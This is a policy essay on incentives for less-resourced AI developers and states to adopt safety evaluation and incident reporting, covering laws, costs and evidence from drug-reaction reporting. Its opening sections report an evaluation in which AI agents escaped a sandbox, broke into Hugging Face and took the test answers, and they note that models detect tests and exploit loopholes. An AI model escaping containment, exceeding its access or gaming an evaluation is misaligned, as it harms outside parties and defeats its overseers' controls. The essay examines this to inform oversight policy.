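# Incentives for less-resourced AI developers and states to adopt safety evaluation and incident reporting

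## Less-resourced developers and states, and what they are asked to do

Safety evaluation is structured testing of an AI model or system for dangerous capabilities, failures and weak safeguards, before or after release. Incident reporting means sending an outside body a record of an event in which an AI system caused harm. The largest AI companies do some of both, mostly voluntarily, and a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of both by law. Smaller developers and poorer states often lack the staff, money or incentive to do either. Governments, international funds and private bodies can offer them incentives, and long experience in fields such as medicine and aviation shows which ones work.

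A case from July 2026 involved both activities. Hugging Face runs a public platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described a break-in that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from end to end. The attacker entered the company's data-processing machines through a malicious dataset, then collected access credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face could not name the model behind the attack.

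Five days later, OpenAI identified the agents as its own. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company noticed suspicious activity in its own systems only on 19 July, three days after the victim had gone public. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman: "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models."

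The evaluation tested hacking skill. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI's researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, escaped, and broke into Hugging Face to take the answers to the test.

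OpenAI told the public about this, but Arnold and Llerena argue that it may have had no legal duty to. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three laws define identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The fourth applies only if a model deceives its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". It is unclear from public accounts whether the agents deceived OpenAI or just used every means they could find. The condition about catastrophic risk seems even harder to meet, since nobody was hurt and the financial loss was limited.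 Arnold and Llerena object that developers must know what an event meant before they have a duty to report it, when the point of reporting is to find that out.

### How an evaluation works

An evaluator chooses a risk, runs tests, judges the result and acts on it. OpenAI had chosen cyber offence, one of four risks listed in the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, lists the others: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the AI system. A developer that adapts a model for a clinic would choose a narrower risk, such as wrong doses.

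Some evaluators test a model with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Others do red teaming, in which people look for weaknesses and ways to misuse the system. Under the EU code, evaluators should have adequate computing power, staff and documentation. Where appropriate, they should also have a version of the model with most of its safeguards removed, so that they can test capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. The code recommends at least twenty business days of access before release.

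An evaluation score is of little use until someone has decided what score would be too high. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends setting capability thresholds in advance where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also asks evaluators to separate a model's inherent harmful capabilities from the risk that remains once safeguards are on. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A reassuring result may therefore mean either that the model is safe or that it detected the test.

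The next step is to decide whether to release the model, add safeguards, restrict who can use it, or hold it back. For a system already in use, the choices include removing functions, returning to an earlier version, and shutting it down. An evaluation is only a formality if its results could not change any of these decisions.

Each step requires resources that a small developer may not have. In July, OpenAI failed to contain its own test despite its resources, so small developers now also have to plan for containment.

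### Incidents, near misses and what goes into a report

An incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. A near miss could have caused harm but did not. The field had no agreed definition as of July 2025, and Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use "incident" for both and call the harmful kind a "harm event". They define a hazard separately, as a flawed condition in a system that has not yet led to harm or a near miss. In the OpenAI case, the unknown flaw that let the agents out was a hazard, and the break-in at Hugging Face was an incident. OpenAI would have had a near miss to report if it had caught the agents on the open internet before they touched anyone else's machines.

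Rules differ on what an incident report must contain. Signatories of the EU code must give the root cause, the chain of events, any patterns detected by their monitoring, and the corrective measures they took or recommend. The American state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary, according to Arnold and Llerena. EU signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They must send updates at least every four weeks while a case is open and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

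Hugging Face went further than that in its voluntary disclosure. It described how the attacker got in, what the attacker reached, what the company had checked and found clean, and the repairs. It also recommended that users replace their access tokens, and it informed law enforcement. OpenAI's first summary left more questions unanswered. According to Arnold and Llerena, outsiders still wanted to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, whether similar events had happened before, and what OpenAI would change before it restarted testing.

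Developers use such material to fix their systems, regulators use it to look for new risks and check whether safeguards work, and insurers can use it to estimate what a policy should cost. Wei and Heim point out that a system built for learning rarely serves accountability well, because people who expect a fine for what they disclose tend to keep it to themselves. Public databases avoid this problem by relying on volunteers or the press, but their reports are less detailed. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents. Its 20 July entry on the breach, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (OECD, 2026), classed the event as direct harm to property and organisational assets, a day before the public learned whose agent it was.

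### Which developers the law reaches

A less-resourced developer is a company, laboratory or open-source group that builds or adapts AI models without a dedicated safety staff or budget. Hugging Face is far smaller than OpenAI but does not fit this description, because it had responders working around the clock and outside forensic specialists. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face instead used its own machines to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters. It got through more than 17,000 logged events in hours, a job that would normally have taken days. A reader commenting on the disclosure asked what the "little guys" without such hardware were supposed to do.

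The laws target developers much larger than the less-resourced ones. They sort developers by the computing power used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. SB 53, which is in force, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOPs. Those that also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year fall into a stricter tier and must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

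Developers in both tiers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote, with a ceiling of $1 million per violation, names only large developers. A start-up that trained a model of that size before earning much would have to report incidents to California but, under that clause, would face no fine for failing to do so. Developers also have to report only incidents involving their own models. Even if the July breach had clearly met the definition, the duty to report it would have fallen on OpenAI and not on the company that noticed the attack first.

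New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours and requires more detailed frameworks. Kodama and Chen do not discuss it separately because they find it otherwise so similar to California's law. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena counted Illinois's SB 315 among the existing state laws.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOPs. A company that used at least that much compute to train a model deployed in the EU must meet the AI Act's safety requirements for general-purpose models, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. Signing the code of practice is optional, but a company that declines, as Meta did, must show compliance by other adequate means. The code has applied to signatories since August 2025, and the European Commission is set to begin enforcement in August 2026. China regulates AI by service rather than by model size.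 According to Wei and Heim, its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to open a channel for users' complaints and report illegal content to the government, neither of which involves testing for dangerous capabilities.

Groups that fine-tune a downloaded model (train it a little further for a special purpose), university laboratories with small models, and firms that build software around a commercial model all use far less than 10²⁵ FLOPs in their own training runs. The EU code affects them only by requiring signatories to tell downstream deployers and users which reporting channels exist. Compute is also a stand-in for capability. The World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by what a model can do and sets no compute threshold because, it says, the boundary keeps moving.

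These laws leave evaluation up to developers below the thresholds, and most of the work that gets counted is by leading companies. Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. Such a framework describes how a company plans to manage risk as its models improve, rather than the results of tests. The count also doesn't measure how often a five-person developer tests a model or publishes what it finds.

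### Where states start from

A less-resourced state is one whose government lacks the staff, money or institutions to evaluate AI systems or handle incident reports. It needs more than a firm does: an office to receive reports, staff who can interpret them, and access to government or outside testers.

The most recent baseline is the November 2026 report of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation. Zeng Yi of Renmin University of China led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The writing group came from the Conference and Chinese research institutions. Contributors included the British Standards Institution, Smart Africa, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, so some contributors work for companies that such governance would bind.

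For each of 24 countries, the researchers searched public documents for answers to 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an official channel for AI incident reports exists. The answers feed into 22 indicators. On each indicator, a country gets a grade of S (the highest), A, B, C or D, based on set conditions rather than a points total. An S or an A counts as "relatively stable arrangements". To earn an A for incident reporting, a country needs an official channel, a legal duty to report, and a published record since 2024 of the authorities receiving or handling a specific case. The rules must mention AI, so a general cybersecurity law does not count.

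Six of the 24 countries passed. Sixteen passed in setting and updating standards, which suggests that governments find it easier to write a standard than to staff a reporting desk. Fewer than 40% had stable arrangements for red teaming and system-level evaluation, and only five countries had them for control over deployment.

These figures could be too high or too low. The researchers recorded a "no" wherever they found no evidence, so a country with a working but unpublicised system scores badly. But they also chose countries partly for the availability of public information, which favours governments that document what they do. Thirteen of the 24 countries are high-income and eight are upper-middle-income; only Egypt, Ethiopia and India are poorer. These three scored about level with the upper-middle-income countries and well below the rich ones, and were markedly weak in technical evaluation.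 But three countries, one of them India, can hardly represent other poorer countries, and the Conference advises against extending its findings beyond the sample. Still, if three quarters of a fairly visible set of governments lack a functioning reporting system, governments outside the sample are unlikely to be doing better.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) gives an older and rougher figure for Africa, where 11 of the 41 states measured (26.8%) showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The data come from the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries in which Africa had the lowest average score of any region on this topic. A country needed only one piece of evidence under any of three headings (government frameworks, government actions, or the work of non-state actors), so it could qualify without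 its government having done anything. Only Kenya had evidence under all three, and the government document the paper cites for Kenya is a digital plan that calls for a future AI strategy.

The survey team gathered its evidence between November 2021 and November 2023, before most governments had thought much about the subject. South Africa published a draft policy framework with a section on safety in 2024, and the African Union adopted a continental strategy that calls for technical safety standards. Writing in 2025, Segun and colleagues still found no AI safety institute (a government body that evaluates advanced AI systems) anywhere in Africa. They did find existing laws that safety efforts could build on, with cybersecurity or cybercrime laws in 39 African countries and data protection laws in 36. Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, and the shortage of computing power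 makes it hard for local groups to run the automated evaluations that are a core part of institutes' work elsewhere.

### Whether small actors matter

Some people question spending money on this because they think the danger lies with a few frontier laboratories. The July breach fits that view. One of the models involved was more capable than any publicly available model, its protections were off, and the harm came before any release. Arnold and Llerena expect this pattern to continue, since frontier developers are likely to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models and the gap between internal and public versions may widen. On this view, a regulator with a small staff should watch a handful of companies closely and leave the rest alone, which is roughly the effect of the compute thresholds.

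The opposing camp points first to open-weight models. Once a model can be downloaded, the World Internet Conference notes, different actors can fine-tune it, build it into products and pass it on. The original developer's tests do not cover those versions. How much danger this adds depends on how far open-weight models trail the frontier. If the lag is months rather than years, capabilities that laboratories now test internally will soon reach people who do no testing. The breach also gives a rough indication of this lag. Hugging Face's investigators had the full log of the attack but could not tell whether it was driven by a hosted model with its safeguards broken or by an unrestricted open-weight one. It turned out to be neither, but they evidently thought an open-weight model could have done it, and they used one to analyze the attack.

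Local use of AI also brings harms, many of which don't require a frontier model. Segun and colleagues describe AI-altered audio clips that circulated during Kenya's 2022 election, and medical tools that could fail mid-diagnosis during a power cut. The World Internet Conference ranks crime and misuse, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing present concerns. It regards catastrophic risk as potentially far-reaching but poorly understood.

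Other organizations may also notice an incident before the developer does. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and published an account of it before OpenAI knew that anything was wrong. In older reporting systems, too, information comes from several sources. Wei and Heim cite a study of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft in the United States, which estimated that 91% of strikes reached the aviation regulator. One central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff alone accounted for 7% of the database and added detail to another 7%.

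Those who want to focus on frontier developers are probably right that the most dangerous capabilities appear there first. They say less about where those capabilities spread next, or who will be affected when something fails. This is a reason to ask small developers for different things than OpenAI. A five-person company that adapts an open-weight model has little reason to run a full set of bioweapons tests, but it can check how its own changes affected the model's safeguards and report what goes wrong in use. Similarly, a poorer state can do a great deal with a working reporting channel before it has a testing laboratory.

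Even that much takes time and money, and outsiders can help in several ways. A direct incentive is a benefit for adopting the practice, such as a payment, a tax or fee reduction, or legal protection, which may be as simple as a lower fine for a small firm. Aid is money from other states or international funds that covers some or all of a state's compliance costs. Technical assistance provides experts, tools or services for a particular task, such as one round of testing before a release. Capacity building supports the people and institutions that will eventually do the task themselves, so it takes years.

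## Why evaluation and reporting are not adopted unaided

Testing an AI system costs money, and it may turn up a fault that costs far more. A developer or government will adopt evaluation or reporting when the gains, as it sees them, at least match the losses:

private benefit + support + expected penalty for not adopting ≥ cost + exposure

Private benefit is what adopters gain for themselves, such as catching a fault before a customer does or winning a contract with a buyer who asks for test results. This benefit can be small, and Arbel (2026) notes in *Catalytic Regulation* that Ford offered seat belts for a $9 surcharge in 1956 and gained no advantage over its competitors. Volvo made a better belt standard equipment in 1959, let its rivals copy it, and became one of the best-known car brands in the world. Governments can increase this benefit by giving preference to tested systems when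 they buy.

Support is anything of value that an outsider gives on condition that the actor adopts evaluation or reporting, such as a grant, a tax credit, a lower fee, or aid to a government. Unconditional money gives no incentive to adopt, although it can help an actor that already wanted to adopt but lacked the funds.

The expected penalty is the size of a fine or other loss, such as losing the right to sell in a large market, multiplied by the chance of suffering it. For most less-resourced developers it is close to zero, because the frontier AI laws don't apply to them. A legal duty may add little even for the companies it covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting in other fields, such as the reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines.

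Cost covers staff, computing power, outside testers and paperwork. Technical assistance lowers it for one task, and capacity building lowers it for every later one. Exposure is the loss an organisation or state expects from disclosing a fault, through lawsuits, fines, or lost customers, trade or reputation. A safe harbour, which shields an organisation from some penalty or liability if it meets stated conditions, lowers the legal part. Confidential handling can lower the rest, including the risk to trade secrets. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) names that risk as a cause of under-reporting, and cites European aviation, where reports are protected, as a field that combines a duty to report with lenient treatment.

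### Who benefits from a report

Suppose a small company finds that its medical chatbot gives wrong doses when users mix two languages, and traces the fault to the open-weight model underneath. It can repair its own product without telling anyone. Reporting the fault would let other companies that build on the model make the same repair, but none would pay for the warning, and some are competitors.

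Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, call pooled, anonymised incident data a public good, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep out people who haven't paid. Markets supply too little of a public good because suppliers can't collect most of its value. The value to outsiders may be especially large in AI. Bommasani and colleagues note that models from different developers can share a weakness, so a trick for getting round one model's safeguards often works on others.

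*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) says that incident reports could help companies improve their products, but could also link a company's name to unsafe ones. Much of the improvement comes from investigating the incident, which a company can do without filing a report. A company that does file may get no response, because according to the same paper, governments and industry have not yet committed to responding to incidents sent to the public databases. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) examined two databases and found that both relied on volunteers and offered no incentive. It concluded that under-reporting was likely, though this is an inference because the databases have no record of unreported incidents.

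One remedy is to reserve some of the benefits of reporting for those who report. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) proposes that companies in India that report incidents get access to anonymised findings from across the industry, and liability protection for reports made in good faith. Restricting access to the findings gives companies a reason to report, but it also withholds warnings from everyone else.

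Trout and colleagues doubt that developers will report near misses that could hurt their reputations under any voluntary scheme. They cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped clients hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits, and conclude that governments must require some disclosure or change liability law. The lead author works for an AI underwriting company, and insurers would gain from the data, though the evidence about hidden information reflects poorly on insurers themselves.

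Evaluation is less of a public good than reporting, because the tester can fix its own system before anyone is hurt. But new testing methods face what Arbel calls an "appropriability problem," where one firm pays to develop a safety technique and shares it, and its competitors use it for free.

### An illustrative example

The figures in this example are illustrative. A small developer is considering an evaluation that would cost $60,000 and bring $20,000 of private benefit. No law penalises it for skipping the evaluation. If there were nothing else to consider, a $40,000 grant would be enough to cover the difference.

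Now suppose the evaluation has a 20% chance of finding a fault that the developer must report. Filing a report costs $5,000 and carries a 10% chance of a $2 million loss, so each report costs $205,000 on average. The duty to report therefore adds 20% of that, or $41,000, to the expected cost of an evaluation, and the grant has to rise to $81,000. If legal protection cuts the chance of the loss to 1%, a report costs $25,000 on average, the duty adds only $5,000, and a $45,000 grant is enough.

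| Situation | Expected cost of reporting, per evaluation | Grant needed |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | $0 | $40,000 |
| Duty to report, no protection | $41,000 | $81,000 |
| Protection cuts the chance of loss to 1% | $5,000 | $45,000 |
| Full legal protection, but half the expected loss is customers leaving | $21,000 | $61,000 |

Money for testing and protection for reporting depend on each other. A funder who offered $40,000 without protection would get either no evaluation or one whose bad results the developer kept to itself. A legislature that offered only protection would also fail, because the developer would still be $45,000 short. A government that assigns the two to separate agencies could easily provide one without the other.

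The size of the fine needed to deter concealment also depends on protection. Without it, a developer that has found a fault saves $205,000 on average by keeping quiet. If the regulator catches one concealment in ten, the fine would have to exceed $2 million, which could bankrupt a small firm. With protection, a fine of just over $250,000 would be enough. But a fine for hiding faults, without any duty to look for them, gives the developer another reason not to test.

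Legal protection does not prevent losses from customers leaving, as the last row of the table shows. If the $2 million is compensation for people the system harmed, protection also shifts that loss to them.

The spending could still be worthwhile. If a report saved a hundred other firms $5,000 each, it would be worth $500,000 to them. That is $100,000 per evaluation, which exceeds even the $81,000 grant.

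Bommasani and colleagues suggest that developers could be exempt from some reporting duties if they test enough before release and publish a summary. This would make testing more attractive, but regulators would lose reports from the developers best equipped to write them.

### What testing and reporting cost

Published prices for the computing needed to run an evaluation range from under a dollar to tens of thousands of dollars. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimated that Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, cost $197.14 to run on GPT-4.5 and $1.57 on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. The hardest level of GAIA, a test of general assistants, cost $1,265 on GPT-4.5 and $9.37 on DeepSeek-R1. These are April 2025 prices, and newer models have since overtaken both, but they show how much the cost depends on the model tested. A small developer that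 adapts a cheap open-weight model can run a standard hacking benchmark for a few dollars.

Agents cost more to evaluate because they read files, run commands and retry over many steps. *EarlyEval* (2026) found that one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, costs several hundred dollars with a frontier model. A pass through a related benchmark that includes images cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. Developers repeat such tests whenever they change something. Thirty passes at $2,200 would cost $66,000, slightly more than the evaluation in the example costs.

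At the upper end of costs, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. That is less than $2 an attempt, and a firm with one model would need only a fraction of the attempts. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a $22,000 set of trials in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold, largely because of the software wrapped around the model. Expert help in choosing that software could save a small developer more than a modest grant would provide.

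Most of these benchmarks measure how useful a model is, rather than how dangerous. The prices also leave out the salaries of the people who choose the tests, write new ones where none exist (for doses in a particular clinic, say) and judge the results. For many small developers, exposure and the need for skilled staff are probably bigger obstacles than computing power.

Reporting has a fixed cost, which is a heavier burden for a small firm. Under the EU code of practice, a case that stays open for three months requires an initial report, about three updates and a final report. The $5,000 in the example would leave $1,000 for each document, including finding the root cause. Small developers fall outside that code, but Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, some of which are small, to report serious incidents.

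Companies need to pay for monitoring before they have any incidents to report. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge this elsewhere in their report, but they regard reporting as cheap compared with other regulation because a company pays only when something goes wrong, which is true only of the paperwork. Governments that receive reports also have costs. The same report cites an estimate that handling mandatory reports for ten years would cost the American cybersecurity agency billions of dollars. A poorer state could run a much smaller system, but it would still need staff to read the reports.

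### Why states break their agreements

Scholars of international relations have long argued over what stops states from keeping their promises. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states generally try to honour their treaties, though they admit that nobody can prove this or its opposite. They argue that governments help write the treaties they sign, and that officials follow established rules because recalculating costs and benefits every time would take too much effort.

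On this view, most violations have innocent causes. Treaty language is often unclear, some states lack the capacity to do what they promised, and large social or economic changes take time. Capacity matters more for some duties than for others. Even the poorest state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but cutting pollution requires laws, inspectors and scientists, because private companies do the polluting. AI incident reporting is more like cutting pollution.

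The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, required members to report their annual consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, one group of these chemicals. Four years after the signing, only about half had fully complied. An expert group set up by the members found that the great majority of the others were developing countries, most of which could not comply without technical help.

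Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that high compliance may only mean that treaties require little. They compare states to school orchestras that still make few mistakes after losing most of their rehearsals, because they have switched to easier music. They argue that the proper measure of a treaty is its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. By this standard even the Montreal Protocol looks shallow to them, since most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification.

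A simple model shows why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to lower them, but each is tempted to cheat. If they agree on a 5% reduction, the threat of suspending cooperation for two periods is enough to deter cheating. As the agreed reduction grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the punishment has to last longer. Above a reduction of about 37%, even the threat of permanent punishment cannot deter cheating. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern holds under a wide range of them.

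Downs and colleagues also describe states that could have complied but did not. Under eleven international fisheries commissions, rich countries were often the main violators. Monitoring catches was expensive, but they could have done it. They saw little point in restraining their own fleets when others would ignore the limits. Oil tankers likewise discharged far more oil than the rules allowed for decades. Compliance became almost perfect after a new agreement required special ballast tanks and let ports detain ships without the right certificate. Detention would cost the operator about $20,000 a day.

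The new rule was also easier to check, so we cannot tell from the tanker case how much of the improvement came from the penalty. Downs and colleagues describe their cases as counterexamples and do not claim they are typical. Chayes and Chayes accept that some states sign human rights treaties without intending to keep them. The two sides disagree mostly about how common each kind of failure is, which neither paper measures.

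The two accounts differ on whether aid works without penalties. If Chayes and Chayes are right, compliance should rise once poor states have money, expertise and clear rules, and penalties would add little. If Downs and colleagues are right, aid will work for shallow duties but fail for deep ones, because recipients will take the money and leave the burdensome part undone. For example, a government might adopt incident reporting only on paper, accepting funds for an AI incident office but withholding any report that could drive away investors. Countries that reported disease outbreaks have similarly feared losing trade.

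The World Internet Conference found that far more governments had stable arrangements for standards than for incident reporting. Either limited staff or fear of embarrassment could explain this gap, because a reporting system needs more staff than standards do and also produces more embarrassment.

### Telling lack of means from lack of will

An actor that cannot report looks the same from outside as one that will not, but comparing the costs and benefits of adoption helps to distinguish them. An actor is unwilling if the costs outweigh the benefits, and unable if it would benefit overall but cannot find the money or people to start. A firm that would gain $70,000 from a $60,000 evaluation, but has $10,000 in the bank and nobody to run the tests, needs a loan or a borrowed expert. A grant to a richer firm facing the same costs and benefits would not increase adoption, because that firm would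 test anyway.

Arbel gives an example of companies that had the money but lacked the incentive. American drug companies had plenty of money in 1983, when Congress created a tax credit for research on rare diseases, and the credit led them to direct new spending to that research. He sees the same problem at large AI companies and says that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but gave the team 1% to 2%.

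Asking an actor why it hasn't complied rarely settles whether the cause is a lack of means. Chayes and Chayes themselves call incapacity a "defence", something a state puts forward to excuse a breach, and an offer of money gives every actor a reason to plead poverty. Comparing actors under the same duty is more useful. If rich ones comply and poor ones don't, as with the ozone data, a lack of means is the more likely cause. If rich ones also break the rule, as in the fisheries, money alone won't solve the problem.

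The stage at which an incident is lost can also help explain why it goes unreported. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) sets out the stages an incident must pass before it appears in a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, and record and disclose the incident. The people who run the database must then find it and judge it to be within scope. A company that loses incidents before the recording stage may lack tools or training. Incidents involving AI agents are easy to miss because, as Trout and colleagues point out, agents can keep running normally while they produce plausible wrong answers. A company with detailed logs and no reports is more likely to be worried about exposure. But a company that fears lawsuits also has a reason not to keep logs, so missing records don't always indicate a lack of tools or training.

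A government can learn more about why developers don't adopt evaluation and reporting by offering free testing and promising to keep the results confidential. Developers that accept and then report their faults mainly lacked the means, so the right response is more technical help or capacity building. Those that accept the tests but won't file reports are probably worried about exposure, so legal protection will help them more than a larger grant. Those that refuse the offer either see little value in testing or don't trust the promise. If a credible guarantee of confidentiality doesn't persuade them, only a payment for adopting or a penalty for not adopting is likely to.

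Mistaking unwillingness for inability, or the reverse, can waste money or do harm. Aid to an unwilling government can pay for an office that never handles a case. Fining a developer that cannot detect its own failures won't produce reports, and may push it out of the market or lead it to hide what little it knows.

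## Payments, tax credits and fee relief for organisations

A funder can pay an organisation a set fee for each report it files. This costs the funder nothing if nobody reports, but people may file trivial reports to collect the fee. A grant pays for an evaluation, often in advance. A voucher also does this, but the developer can spend it only with approved testers. A tax credit takes a share of a firm's safety spending off its tax bill, so the firm must first find the money and later owe enough tax to use the credit. A regulator or certifier can waive a fee, but the waiver is worth no more than the fee. A funder that already pays an organisation regularly can also cut the payment if the organisation doesn't report.

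Governments and donors have made similar payments to states for achieving results and to American doctors for adopting electronic health records. The experiments closest to incident reporting paid doctors to report drug reactions.

### Paying doctors to report drug reactions

Clinical trials are usually too small to reveal rare side effects, so regulators rely on doctors to report suspected reactions once a drug is on sale. Routledge and Bracchi (2023), in *Improving the spontaneous reporting of suspected adverse drug reactions*, cite a review of 37 studies that found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. They also examined six systematic reviews covering 101 studies of ways to increase reporting. Only nine of these studies involved payments or other rewards, and most combined the reward with training or easier forms. In Spain, for example, hospital doctors received payments worth 5% to 7%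 of their salary, but the researchers introduced several other measures at the same time, so the effect of the money is unknown.

Extra reports are useful only if regulators can learn from them. *Impact of information letters on the reporting rate of adverse drug reactions* (Johansson, Hägg and Wallerstedt, 2011) rated a report as high quality if Swedish rules required doctors to send it, for instance because the reaction was serious or unexpected. By that standard, a scheme that brings in many reports of minor, known reactions achieves little.

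In *Stimulating reporting of adverse drug reactions by using a fee*, Feely, Moriarty and O'Connor (1990) describe paying junior doctors in Ireland about $3.50 for each report they completed and handed to a designated senior colleague. Reports rose almost 50-fold over six weeks, from a very low starting point. They fell substantially within six weeks of the fee ending, which suggests that the money mattered. But the doctors also had a colleague nearby to report to, and Routledge and Bracchi note that the experiment could not separate the two effects. They give no count of serious reactions among the paid reports, so we cannot infer the reports' quality from the increase.

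A Swedish trial came closer to testing a reward by itself. Doctors in two counties received the same letter about the purpose of reporting, but in one county the letter also promised two lottery tickets, worth about €5, for each report over six months. Suspected reactions reported from that county rose 59%, from 39 in the same period of the previous year to 62, while the other county reported 50 in both years. Routledge and Bracchi note that the difference was apparently not statistically significant. If the reactions were independent events, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten. With only one county in each group, a single enthusiastic clinic could also have caused the difference. The quality of reports does not seem to have fallen, since 40% of the reactions from the lottery county were serious, compared with 32% from the other.

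The largest sustained increase came from a hospital that combined a bonus with a fine. In *A time series analysis of the effects of financial incentives*, Chang, Xi and colleagues (2017) studied a university hospital in Zhengzhou, China. In 2009 the hospital began paying staff 20 renminbi (about €2.50) for each report and fining them 50 renminbi for each one they withheld. Pharmacists found the withheld cases by checking patients' charts afterwards. The median number of reports per year rose from 29 before the scheme to 277 in its first three years and 666 in the next three.

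The study had no comparison hospital, and Chang and colleagues credit new management rules as well as the money, so the later increase in particular may have other causes. Routledge and Bracchi report that the number of serious reports did not rise. If so, almost all the extra reports in the nearly tenfold increase must have been about milder reactions. The scheme paid the same for a mild rash as for liver failure, and mild reactions are far more common.

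Cash may not be necessary to encourage reporting. *Adverse drug reaction reporting in a large tertiary hospital* describes a hospital in Saudi Arabia that publicly commended staff who reported reactions and nominated them for a monthly award. Reports increased by 40.6 a month (95% confidence interval 26.1 to 55.1). Routledge and Bracchi add that the rewards included a day off work, which has substantial value even though it isn't cash.

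Health workers disagree about being paid to report. In Sweden, 78% of the doctors who answered a survey thought that a financial reward was not a proper way to increase reporting, and some argue that reporting is already part of a doctor's job. About 65% of the pharmacists surveyed for *Community pharmacists' knowledge and perspectives of reporting adverse drug reactions in Australia* agreed that payment would encourage them to report, and 92% wanted software that would fill in the patient's details automatically. These surveys show what people find acceptable, which may differ from what changes their behaviour.

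Payments also leave some obstacles to reporting in place. Zakumumpa, Ndagije and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding causes of incomplete reports of adverse drug reactions*, interviewed clinicians at 12 health facilities in Uganda about why reports on an HIV drug were incomplete. The clinicians cited a lack of incentives, heavy workloads, a shortage of laboratory supplies and a fear that a full report would invite scrutiny of their own decisions. Paying only for complete reports might help with the lack of incentives, but a clinician who feared an inquiry would probably give up a small payment to avoid one. An AI developer would have far more to lose, because it would be reporting a fault in its own product.

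### Training as a comparison

Training also produces a sharp increase in reporting followed by a decline, and researchers have tested it more rigorously than payment. Potlog Shchory, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting*, randomly chose one of three Israeli hospitals for a five-month programme. Its doctors and nurses attended 45-minute lectures, saw posters in their work areas, and received text messages every two weeks and twice-weekly visits from programme staff. After adjustment for factors such as profession and specialty, the odds that a staff member reported a reaction were 74.1 times those at the other two hospitals (95% confidence interval 21.11 to 260.1).

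This odds ratio makes the effect look larger than it was, because it compares the odds that a person reported at all, not the number of reports. Over the 17 months of the study, the trained hospital filed 288 reports and the other two filed 48 between them, a sixfold difference. Of the 288 reports, 285 came through paper binders that the researchers had placed only in the trained hospital's departments. All three hospitals could also report through the health ministry's website, where the trained hospital filed three reports and the others filed 10 and 38. The study therefore tested training together with an easier way to report, and the easier way may explain much of the difference.

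The effect also faded during the nine months of follow-up, when reporting at the trained hospital fell almost to its starting level and below that of the comparison hospitals. The researchers counted reports but did not grade their seriousness, so the study does not show whether their quality was maintained.

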